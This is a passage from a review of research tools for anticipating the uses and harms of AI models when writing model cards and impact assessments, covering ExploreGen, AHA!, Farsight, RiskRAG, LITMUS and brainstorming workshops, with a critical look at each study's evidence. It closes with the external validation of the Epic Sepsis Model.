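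GPT-4 produced three uses for each domain, 138 in all. It described each use by the same five elements that Rao and colleagues use. In one example from the humanitarian aid domain, refugee agencies match relatives' faces to reunite separated families.

GPT-4 also sorted the uses into existing, upcoming and unlikely, and gave a one-sentence reason for each. It marked eight as unlikely, including detecting plant diseases, which doesn't involve faces. The researchers discarded those eight when they assessed how realistic the list was.

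This filter suits a company looking for products, but it could remove entries that a model card needs. The researchers count impossible uses as "unlikely", but people sometimes attempt those anyway. The smile detector's card had to exclude emotion detection because someone might try it. A use can also count as realistic without working well. ExploreGen's list includes assessing mental health from facial expressions, which a company could build and sell whether or not the assessments were valid.

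The researchers then gave GPT-4 the text of the AI Act and told it to act as an experienced judge. GPT-4 expanded each use into a description of a hypothetical system and classified that system as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk, with a quotation from the Act and an explanation. It classified 10 uses as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk.

Finally, the researchers looked for uses that scientists had overlooked. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to compare each description with the titles and abstracts of 3 million papers, and found no close match for 16 uses, including identifying illegal loggers. Scientists had not entirely overlooked some of the others. For example, the 16 include checking voters' identities to prevent fraud, but the researchers' own literature review lists voter identification and cites a paper on electronic voting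 with facial recognition.

### Changing one element

The five elements are most useful for showing what a risk depends on. Suppose a police force wants to search recorded video for a suspect:

| Element | Starting use |
|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Solving a crime |
| Capability | Identifying suspects in recorded video |
| User | The police |
| Person affected | Suspects, and anyone else in the recording |

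GPT-4 labelled a use like this high-risk, but it classed live identification by the police as prohibited. Changing only the capability, so that the system identifies people live as they cross a public square, also changes the practical risk. Detectives can check a match from a recording before they act on it, whereas an officer who receives a live match may stop the wrong person within minutes.

If the police are instead searching the recording for a missing child, a false match wastes time but is unlikely to put anyone in prison, while a missed match becomes much more serious. The same model may therefore need a different threshold, and a card that reports only one would be a poor guide for one of these uses.

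A writer can easily leave out the detail that determines how a use is labelled. Another entry in the list describes the police and security companies "identifying individuals in surveillance footage", almost the same wording as the entry about suspects. GPT-4 labelled it prohibited because the identification was in real time, but none of the entry's five elements mentions timing. The model probably added that detail when it expanded the entry into a hypothetical system. Anyone using this method should check what the model has assumed before relying on its label.

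### What the practitioners thought

Twelve AI developers and 13 compliance experts, who check systems against legal rules, assessed ExploreGen's output. Seven took part in person, and the researchers recruited the other 18 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Most raters judged each of the 130 remaining uses realistic, and one participant recognised uses that their company was already working on.

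To measure coverage, the researchers read 97 papers on face recognition and extracted 75 uses. GPT-4's list included 96% of them, though the matching was generous. For example, detecting fatigue in general counted as the same use as detecting it in drivers. GPT-4 missed three uses: giving real-time information about visitors to high-profile buildings, helping tourists meet people, and displaying a passer-by's name and social media activity on smart glasses. The last is a serious omission because it would let a stranger identify someone in the street, and a paper had described it as early as 2011.

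Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that no list could cover every context. The 96% figure is also based on uses already in print, and GPT-4 may have read many of the same papers during training. If so, the comparison partly tests its memory. The figure gives little idea of how well the tool would work with a new kind of model that nobody has written about.

GPT-4's risk labels matched the majority view of three compliance experts for 94.5% of the uses. But the experts saw each label and GPT-4's reasoning before giving their own opinion, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers suspect that some participants simply accepted GPT-4's label. They planted one wrong label to check attention, but participants who missed it could stay in the study if they passed two other checks.

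The experts' majority view isn't a perfect standard either. Of the three who assessed the search of recorded video, two thought the law should class it as prohibited and one thought it low-risk. By majority vote GPT-4 was wrong, although it had rejected "prohibited" on the grounds that the ban covers only live identification. Asking lawyers to label the uses independently, before they saw GPT-4's answers, would have been a better test.

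GPT-4 had labelled more than half the uses high-risk or prohibited. The developers, who didn't see these labels, considered most uses only slightly or moderately risky for society, according to the paper. Each of those two answers apparently made up about 20% to 25% of the ratings, so together they may not be a majority. The researchers take the gap between the labels and the ratings as a sign that developers find it hard to recognise risk. That may well be true, but the two scales measure different things. Someone can reasonably think that a face check for staff at a power station does society little harm, even if the law regulates it strictly.

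Compliance experts found the tool more useful than developers did. One developer felt overwhelmed by 138 entries, and another said that product teams usually start with a use and then look for a technology. A developer of a reusable model has a technology but no fixed use, and so might get more out of such a list. However, none of the trial's tasks involved writing a model card.

### From uses to harms

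Two other tools help people work out whom a system might harm once they know roughly what it will do. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a described use, such as software that screens job applicants. It makes a table with the affected people and organisations down the side and types of error across the top. For each cell it writes an unfinished story, such as one in which the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified and who may be harmed as a result. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete the stories.

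GPT-3 and 98 workers wrote 4,113 completions meant to describe harms from five uses, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis. Only 7% were nonsense or described no real harm. People wrote more about demeaning stereotypes when software failed to detect toxic messages, and more about lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly flagged someone for sending them.

The researchers report that workers and GPT-3 together found a wider range of harms than either did alone. For hiring, the combined answers contained an average of 13.6 kinds of harm per affected group, compared with 11.1 in the workers' answers and 10.9 in GPT-3's. But the combined set had about twice as many answers, and adding answers can never reduce the number of kinds. To show that mixing the sources helps, the researchers would have needed to compare the combined set with an equally large set from one source.

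Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results. All of them found sensible harms that they doubted they would have thought of themselves. Several worried that teams would have to sift through hundreds of harms. The tool also mainly covers harms from model errors, so it is weak on misuse, which can cause harm even when the model works perfectly.

In early tests, when a story left out what would happen after the system gave its answer, workers and GPT-3 tended to describe troubling uses instead of consequences. Buçinca and colleagues therefore made the stories more specific, but a model card writer looking for unlisted uses could try leaving the stories vague.

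Farsight, a tool from Google, works inside programs for writing instructions for language models. As someone drafts an instruction, it displays news reports of related AI incidents and generates lists of possible uses, affected people and harms. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people at a large technology company. Each participant first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a toxicity classifier with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined existing advice. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

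People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer. The increases are a better result than longer lists made with the tool open, because they suggest that participants had learned something that lasted at least a few minutes. Many had first thought about how the software might fail, and later considered who would use it and for what.

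The toxicity classifier is the same kind of model as Perspective. Farsight sometimes suggested that personnel departments might use it to screen job applicants, which most participants hadn't expected. The difficulty they mentioned most often was imagining uses, and one said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it".

The extra harms were rated no more likely or severe, on average, than the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that quality stayed the same while quantity rose, but the trial could easily have missed a real change in quality in either direction, because the raters barely agreed. Seven people with experience of responsible AI rated the harms, three for each harm, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For the harm that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, the three likelihood ratings were 1, 3 and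 4 on a four-point scale.

### The Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

ExploreGen, AHA! and Farsight all assist one person at a time. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) instead studied teams and combined AI help with two brainstorming methods that predate language models.

The Futures Wheel helps a team follow consequences outwards:

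1. The team writes a trend in the centre of a board. In this study, the trend was that the AI system in question had become mainstream.
2. Everyone considers what would happen next. A consequence goes into the first ring only if the whole team finds it plausible.
3. The team does the same for each of those consequences to fill a second ring, then a third.

With a companion chatbot at the centre, the first ring might include lonely people talking to it every evening. The second might include them phoning their friends less, and the third their friends no longer phoning them, so that someone who gives up the chatbot has nobody to talk to. A team that listed only technical faults would probably miss this harm, because the chatbot works as intended throughout.

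In Empathy Mapping, a team chooses one person the system affects and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Each team in the study did this for two people, one they could relate to and one they couldn't. For software that helps allocate donated kidneys, a team might choose a patient who has waited four years. The patient sees someone else receive a kidney first, hears that a computer did the ranking and thinks there is no point in asking why. From this, the team can identify the risk that patients can't challenge a ranking they don't understand.

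Whichever method they used, teams then marked each idea as a benefit, a risk or neutral, grouped related ideas and proposed remedies for the risks. For comparison, some teams used a third approach, an empty, unstructured board.

### Better for a chatbot than for kidneys

The researchers ran ten workshops with 54 participants from companies and universities in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Participants discussed a companion chatbot in six workshops and a system for monitoring and allocating kidneys in the other four. Half the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, beside their online board. The assistant could offer hints, refine and group ideas, and find reports of real incidents. Afterwards, five paid raters scored each idea.

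| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and the raters found their risks more plausible, more probable and more severe. For the kidney system, the AI made little difference to most scores, although the risks were somewhat more specific to that system and the remedies seemed slightly more effective. The paper reports a 22% increase in ideas for this system, but its counts give 41% (138 ideas with AI and 98 without). Most of the extra ideas were remedies, and the teams with AI found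 only four more risks.

Govers and colleagues suggest that AI help works best when a team knows enough to build on it. Most people can judge whether a chatbot's suggestion about loneliness makes sense, but few can judge one about matching donors. This explanation is plausible, but the result has at least two other possible explanations. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and weren't required to know about transplants, so they may have been unable to tell whether a risk listed for the kidney case was a good one. The teams weren't transplant specialists either, and a transplant surgeon with the same assistant might have done much better.

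Chance could also explain the results, because the design allowed only one workshop for each combination of system, method and AI help. The raters produced hundreds of scores, which makes small differences look statistically reliable, but ideas from the same discussion aren't independent. One unusually inventive team could have raised the scores for all the chatbot ideas produced with AI. The gain in the plausibility of risks was only 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

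Participants who used AI to assess the chatbot felt less anxious, more confident and more willing to recommend it to a friend or relative. The researchers count this as a benefit. It could be one if fear had stopped people from thinking clearly, but a risk assessment isn't supposed to make its writers like the product. People who have just found 96 risks with an AI assistant's help may feel that the assistant will take care of those risks.

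The AI mostly suggested risks related to the model's abilities, while people more often suggested societal and long-term ones. A team that let the AI write the whole list might therefore miss the kind of consequence the Futures Wheel is good for finding.

### When to bring in the AI

An early version of the assistant posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The researchers then changed the assistant to respond only when asked. In the main trial, teams preferred to think for themselves first, and the assistant directly generated fewer than a quarter of the final ideas.

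Govers and colleagues use this to advise on what the AI should do at each stage. At the start, it should check facts and hint at areas the team hasn't considered, without supplying finished ideas. It should contribute ideas only when the team runs out of them, repeats itself or falls silent. Once the board is full, it can do more of the work by grouping ideas, spotting duplicates and pointing out neglected themes. Near the end, it can propose remedies or an unlikely scenario to restart the discussion. Participants also welcomed help with dull tasks such as taking notes.

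Teams often turned to the AI when time was short, and a participant noticed that people then became "less critical of what the tool said". If a team uses the AI mostly in the last ten minutes, bad suggestions may get too little scrutiny. The team could avoid this by setting aside time to review them.

The advice also comes mainly from what participants said and did. The researchers compared teams with and without AI but didn't assign teams to get help early or late, so the effect of timing remains untested. Other evidence is mixed. Some specialists who reviewed AHA! wanted teams to consult it only after thinking for themselves, while others thought beginners needed it as a starting point. Several Farsight users had never listed harms before and were glad to have something to react to.

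A programmer documenting a model alone has no group discussion for AI to disrupt, and may need its help sooner than a team would. It still seems sensible to write down a few uses before asking the AI, since this takes only a few minutes and preserves ideas the programmer might not think of after reading the AI's list. For a specialised field such as transplants, talking to someone who works in it is probably more useful than a longer list.

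### Checking a list against events

All these trials measure whether ideas seem good to readers, as does some related work. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* reports how coherent, well structured, relevant and plausible generated harms are. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) considers their quality and how many categories they cover. Researchers had done little to evaluate conventional impact assessment forms either, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three standard ones.

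Plausibility is worth measuring because people are unlikely to act on absurd ideas. But plausibility ratings may favour familiar ideas over the most useful ones. In 2018, for example, a rater might well have given a low score to the suggestion that researchers would use Perspective to grade language models.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, come closer to a test over time. Their software recommends past AI incidents that the makers of a new product could learn from. They trained it on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. For each product, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared the software's top recommendation with that of a simpler program that matched similar texts. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation in 128 cases (85.3%).

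The software could find incidents that looked relevant to products newer than its training data. For example, in an earlier comparison it matched an email marketing tool with a report of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages. But Tang and colleagues didn't check whether any of the products later caused the harms described. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used in training, so the test partly measures how well the software had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the earlier comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which supports the relevance ratings but doesn't show that the software can predict harm.

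A direct test would treat the list as a set of forecasts. Suppose a developer saves a list of 100 possible uses on the day of release, and two years later researchers find 40 actual uses, 20 of which are on the list. The list's recall, the share of the uses found that it included, is 20/40, or 50%. Its precision, the share of its entries that have been found in use, is 20/100, or 20%, though that could rise because some of the other 80 may be undetected or appear later. The developer would also need a comparison, such as a list written by a person without AI. The lists should be the same length because a longer one will nearly always include more of the uses that occur.

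The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a match. An entry that just said "research" would cover most of the 241 papers that used Perspective, but it wouldn't have warned anyone that Perspective would be used to grade language models. Predicted harms are harder to score, because a good warning may prevent the harm and so look wrong. The researchers could detect this only by comparing the model with similar ones that carried no warning.

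Testing current AI on old cases is unreliable because a model from 2026 has probably read about what people did with Perspective and Whisper, so a list it wrote now for either would be partly hindsight. Researchers could instead use an older model whose training data ended before the release, but the results might not apply to newer models. AHA! used GPT-3, ExploreGen used GPT-4, and the workshops took place in mid-2025 with GPT-4.1. Even RiskLens, published in November 2026, relies on GPT-4o. Today's models are much more capable than these, so the weak result for kidney allocation in particular may be out of date. Better models may also describe unlikely harms more persuasively, which would make ratings of plausibility less useful.

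The cleanest approach is to save a dated list now and later compare it with how the model was used. The developer of a hosted model could check the list against a year of usage data and misuse reports. For an open-weight model, the evidence would have to come from published papers, products and recorded incidents. These would miss many private uses but might still reveal whole categories that the list left out.

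## Drafting a risk section from earlier cards and incident records

A developer can look up what has already gone wrong with similar models instead of asking a language model to list harms mostly from what it learned in training. RiskRAG, the tool for which Rao and colleagues collected Hugging Face's model cards, does this automatically and drafts a risk section from what it finds. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write from.

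### From a description to a report

RiskRAG draws on the 2,672 model cards whose risk text was not a copy of another card's, and on 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused harm or failed badly. Contributors submit news reports to the database, and volunteer editors review them and group reports of the same event.

To decide what a good report needs, the researchers read eight papers on documentation and held design sessions with 16 AI developers. Each developer considered whether to use a language model in a chatbot for filtering job applicants, with a draft risk section to help, and then suggested improvements to the draft. After five rounds, the researchers settled on five requirements. A report should:

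- cover different types of risk specific to the model
- present them in a clear structure
- tie them to particular real-world uses
- offer practical ways to reduce them
- put the most important ones first

Rao and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that generates text:

1. The developer supplies a description of the model. The software compares its meaning with every stored card and incident and picks the closest matches, ten in the version the researchers chose. One matching incident is a glitch that made ChatGPT reply with nonsense.
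2. GPT-4o turns the matches into short phrases, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It drops risks that don't apply and adapts others. For example, a warning that an English model neglects cultures using other languages becomes, for a Chinese model, a warning about cultures that don't use Chinese.
3. ExploreGen lists possible uses, and RiskRAG keeps the four most likely. GPT-4o then links each risk to the uses it affects. Inappropriate suggestions matter for detecting harmful content, while unfair false positives matter for matching people with jobs.
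4. GPT-4o also extracts remedies from similar cards and links them to the risks. For inappropriate suggestions, the remedy is to filter them out.
5. RiskRAG ranks the risks. Those that affect more of the four uses move up, as do those that have already caused real harm. Disclosing personal data therefore comes above repeating biases in the training data, because only the first came from an incident.

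The finished report shows the example uses, a colour-coded chart of the risks for each use, and the remedies.

Two of these steps make RiskRAG less useful for unlisted uses. Keeping only the four most likely uses removes the surprising ones. The ranking also ignores severity, except that it favours risks linked to a real incident. A risk that affects a single use, such as a wrong drug dose, can matter more than a minor fault that affects all four. Rao and colleagues describe the ranking as a simple first method.

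### Telling similar models apart

RiskRAG addresses a gap in the brainstorming tools. ExploreGen lists uses without their harms, while AHA! and Farsight list the harms of a type of use regardless of which model is used. Rao and colleagues give the example of two image generators, one trained on explicit images and the other on safe ones. A tool told only that both generate images will produce the same warnings for each. CardGen, an earlier tool, drafts cards from a model's research paper and code, but many models on Hugging Face have neither.

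The researchers tried RiskRAG on four models that had 5 to 60 downloads each and no risk sections. One generates anime characters, including explicit images. RiskRAG drafted 25 risks for it, 13 of them from incidents. They included promoting abusive or violent material, reinforcing social biases and damaging people's reputations by associating them with offensive content. Another was that the model could produce illegal content because its training data included images of child sexual abuse. RiskRAG drew this factual claim about the data from records of other systems, so the developer would need to investigate it at once instead of simply publishing it.

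Rao and colleagues inspected the four reports and found the risks relevant. Three of the researchers gave the reports average scores of at least 4 out of 5 for coverage, clarity and relevance to particular uses, but only 2.67 for remedies. They suggest the remedies score was low because existing cards contain little about remedies, leaving RiskRAG little to retrieve.

It is less clear how specific the reports are to each model. When an incident record doesn't name a model, RiskRAG links it to any model that does the same task, so some of the 13 incident-based risks might also appear in a report on the safe image generator. Otherwise, RiskRAG relies on the developer's description, and has little basis for telling the two models apart if that description doesn't mention that the training images were explicit.

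### Tests against good cards and with readers

The researchers first checked whether RiskRAG could reproduce risks that developers had already recorded. They took the most-downloaded tenth of their cards, had RiskRAG draft risks from the model descriptions alone, and compared these with the originals. Of these 267 cards, 215 contained usable risks. With ten similar cards to work from, RiskRAG found 75% of the recorded risks (its recall), but only 20% of its drafted risks matched a recorded one (its precision). For a card with eight recorded risks, RiskRAG would draft about 30 risks and find six of the eight.

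Some of the other 24 could still be good warnings, because even popular cards are incomplete. For example, the card for Google's flan-t5-large mentions biased training data and harmful content, and RiskRAG added risks from false statements, unsupported languages and malicious use. The researchers examined the risks drafted for ten popular models and judged most of them relevant, though some repeated each other or concerned a different model's use.

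The recall figure may be too high. The researchers removed exact copies of risk sections from the collection, but slightly edited copies could remain. If RiskRAG retrieved an edited copy of the text it was supposed to reproduce, that would count as a success.

Next, 50 developers each saw the original risk section for one text-generating model and a RiskRAG report for another. Their task was to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. The RiskRAG report was preferred by 74%. The developers rated the RiskRAG reports 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the original sections. For relevance to the hiring task, the scores were 4.27 and 4.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak result for a tool designed to tie risks to uses, and Rao and colleagues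 suggest combining RiskRAG with Farsight. They also measured only the developers' opinions of the reports, not the quality of the emails.

A larger study examined how 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals reasoned when choosing between two models. Each participant made two choices, one between models for describing news photographs and one between speech recognisers for broadcast subtitles, including Whisper. Participants first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a relevant incident, along with either the original risk sections or RiskRAG reports, and could change their choice. For the speech recognisers, the incident was Whisper inventing violent language during pauses.

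After reading RiskRAG reports, developers and designers named more risks when explaining their choices and weighed the trade-offs better. Developers also named more remedies. The improvement among media professionals could have been chance. Some participants planned further checks or training, including one who wrote that even a large model needs thorough testing for bias.

The effect on their decisions was less clear:

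- **Confidence:** Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Rao and colleagues say that confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference between the reports wasn't statistically significant.
- **Changed choices:** Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading RiskRAG reports and 76% after reading the originals, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, or about three people. Media professionals didn't change their minds more often with RiskRAG.
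- **Preference:** RiskRAG was the favourite of 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals. The group that liked it most was the one whose explanations had not clearly improved, so preference seems a poor guide to whether a report helps.

The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone made better choices, because they had deliberately picked models of similar quality. Nobody deployed a model either, so the study can't show whether the reports prevent harm. The most important gap is that all these participants read finished reports, while RiskRAG is for people who write model cards. No evaluation included a developer correcting a draft and publishing it.

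### What incident records add

Incident records are worth using because they contain harms that developers rarely mention. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks on Hugging Face cards with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 recorded incidents, using GPT-4o for most of the sorting.

| Type of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
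|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' remaining warnings concerned bias, offensive output and technical failures. These problems also account for about half of the recorded incidents, so developers have reason to warn about them. But they seldom mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of incidents. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest warning on a card for a text-to-video model was that it "outputs realistic faces", which is too vague to alert a bank or a potential victim.

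The table doesn't show how common each harm is. Incident databases depend on what journalists report, and a deepfake scam is easier to report than a gradual decline in the quality of people's jobs. Researchers' frameworks may therefore be better for slow harms, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that RiskRAG's coverage of these is probably incomplete. They suggest adding more incident databases so that it depends less on any one. This would help with gaps in a single database but not with biases the databases share. *RiskNet* (2026), for example, is a large new collection of AI incidents that also comes from the news.

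### Checking each risk against published evidence

A developer with a list of possible risks still has to decide which ones apply. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from IBM Research that searches for evidence about each one. The tool combines a description of the use with a risk from a standard list of 24 to form a claim, such as that unfair discrimination is a risk in voice commands for cars. A language model splits this claim into smaller ones. The tool searches the web for documents about each smaller claim and estimates whether they support it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the tool marks the risk as applicable. It also shows the user the evidence on both sides.

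For the main test, a language model rewrote 200 real incidents as descriptions of systems that hadn't yet failed. ChatGPT supplied another 120 pairs of a use and a risk that didn't apply to it. The researchers compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and worded each claim in two ways.

| Tool and wording | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
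| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |

LITMUS had an F1 of 0.91 with both wordings, which is good, but calling every pair a risk would already give 0.77. The negative wording produced far fewer false alarms and nearly six times as many missed risks, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the wording doesn't affect LITMUS. The 120 harmless pairs were deliberately unrelated, which probably made them easier to classify than the doubtful cases a developer would want help with.

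LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. When the researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only a third had the title of a real paper or report, and 14 were correct in every detail. LITMUS links to pages that its search has found, so a reader can check them.

A source LITMUS cites can be real but irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, LITMUS assesses software that analyses vehicle data to improve driver safety. It gives a 98% probability that exposure to toxic content is a risk, citing a document that says text from public websites often contains such content. The document may be right, but the software may never have been trained on such text. Three experts reviewed 50 of the tool's records and reached a majority view on whether the evidence was relevant in 47 of them. LITMUS's assessment matched that view in 38. LITMUS doesn't rate the credibility of its sources, though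 users can restrict it to a collection they trust.

Published successes can also hide a risk. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after its software predicted prices badly. When the researchers gave LITMUS an anonymous description of price-forecasting software, it found studies of accurate models and ruled out poor performance as a risk. But accurate results from earlier models don't guarantee that a new one will perform well.

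### Presenting risks to readers

Even a well-supported risk section helps only if people can use it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a one-page summary meant for both experts and people without technical training. Three focus groups with 12 people helped design it. The card describes one use of an AI system, including its benefits, risks and their remedies, data, model accuracy, and where to report problems. A QR code links to the full report.

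The researchers then recruited 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used.

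| Group | Email quality (1–5), card | Email quality, report | Average time, card | Average time, report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| Public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |

These differences are large, though the scoring may have favoured the card. The best emails had to use varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and remedies, and the card sets these out under separate headings, so someone could score well by taking a point from each. The researchers didn't test whether readers understood the system correctly or noticed anything missing from the card. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and Bogucka and colleagues say that cards shouldn't replace detailed reports.

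Still, a page like this could help warnings about an AI scribe reach a hospital's doctors. Tirupathi and colleagues suggest using LITMUS to supply the evidence and the Impact Assessment Card to present it.

### Can old harms warn of new uses?

Tirupathi and colleagues largely concede that records of past harm won't reveal a use that nobody has tried. LITMUS will find little or no support for a new danger, so it will classify the danger as not supported, just as it would a risk that the evidence contradicts. Tirupathi and colleagues advise users to treat such results as gaps in the evidence and to ask experts about emerging dangers. LITMUS also can't discover an unlisted use, because someone has to describe the use first.

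However, old failures often recur in new uses. For instance, a record of Perspective's early trouble with the word "gay" would have been relevant to researchers who later used it to grade language models. In an example from Tang and colleagues, their software, RiskLens, matched a digital wallet with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products have different purposes, but both store private information.

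The writer still has to judge whether a match applies, because the new product may have safeguards that the old one lacked. After 21 people tried RiskLens, Tang and colleagues added 13 points of comparison, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and local laws.

Old records are less useful when a system's purpose causes the harm, rather than a fault. Canon's smile-detecting door could work perfectly and still pressure employees to look happy. A record of inaccurate smile detection wouldn't reveal that problem, though a record of another employer monitoring its staff's moods might. RiskRAG could be more likely to find such cases if it kept a few unlikely uses alongside the four most likely ones.

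The other main objection is that developers will use ready-made text instead of thinking through the risks themselves. Hugging Face already has thousands of copied risk sections, and RiskRAG could fill thousands more with text that looks original. If later versions of the tool retrieved those drafts, the same warnings would keep being reused without anyone having checked them.

Rao and colleagues reply that RiskRAG should "assist, not replace, developers", who can delete irrelevant risks and add their own. They argue that a draft is a better start than a blank page, especially for people with little motivation to look for harms. They acknowledge that RiskRAG makes mistakes, such as listing the creation of misleading images as a risk of a model that could only describe images. They consider such errors a limited danger because they expect developers to correct them.

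That expectation is optimistic, given how many developers leave the section empty or copy it. But real incidents might make some developers think harder, as the vivid stories did in the trial by Nahar and colleagues. An unchecked draft could still be better for readers than nothing if it is clearly labeled as unchecked.

Developers could make these drafts more trustworthy by giving the source of each risk and noting whether they had tested for it, ruled it out or left it unexamined. Readers could then tell which warnings came from earlier cards or incident records and which were findings about the model itself. Some of the most useful warnings, such as the size limit on Nvidia's PeopleNet card, can only come from testing the model.

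## The sepsis model that did worse when a hospital tested it

A model can do much worse than its documentation suggests even when people use it as the developer intended. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs quick treatment. Its developer, Epic Systems, makes patient-record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record, and the software alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold.

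Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Other hospitals had to decide whether results from those systems would hold for their own patients.

### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The data covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

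The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The AUC takes in every possible threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. The researchers used a score of 6, and their published counts are enough to fill in this table:

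| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the cases. Precision was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Specificity, the share of stays without sepsis in which the model correctly raised no alert, was 29,775 ÷ 35,903, or 83%. Patient Safety Solutions quotes the same three rates from the paper. Checking patients at random would have given a precision of 7%, so an alert less than doubled the chance of finding a case.

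Clinicians had also spotted many of these cases themselves. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed even more cases, and the change couldn't have affected the AUC.

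Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and timed the onset of each by when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

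Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria at 10 a.m., the model raises an alert at noon, and a doctor notices the problem and orders antibiotics at 1 p.m. The alert counts as a success under Epic's definition because it came an hour before the doctor acted, but as a miss under the clinical definition because it came two hours after the patient met the criteria.

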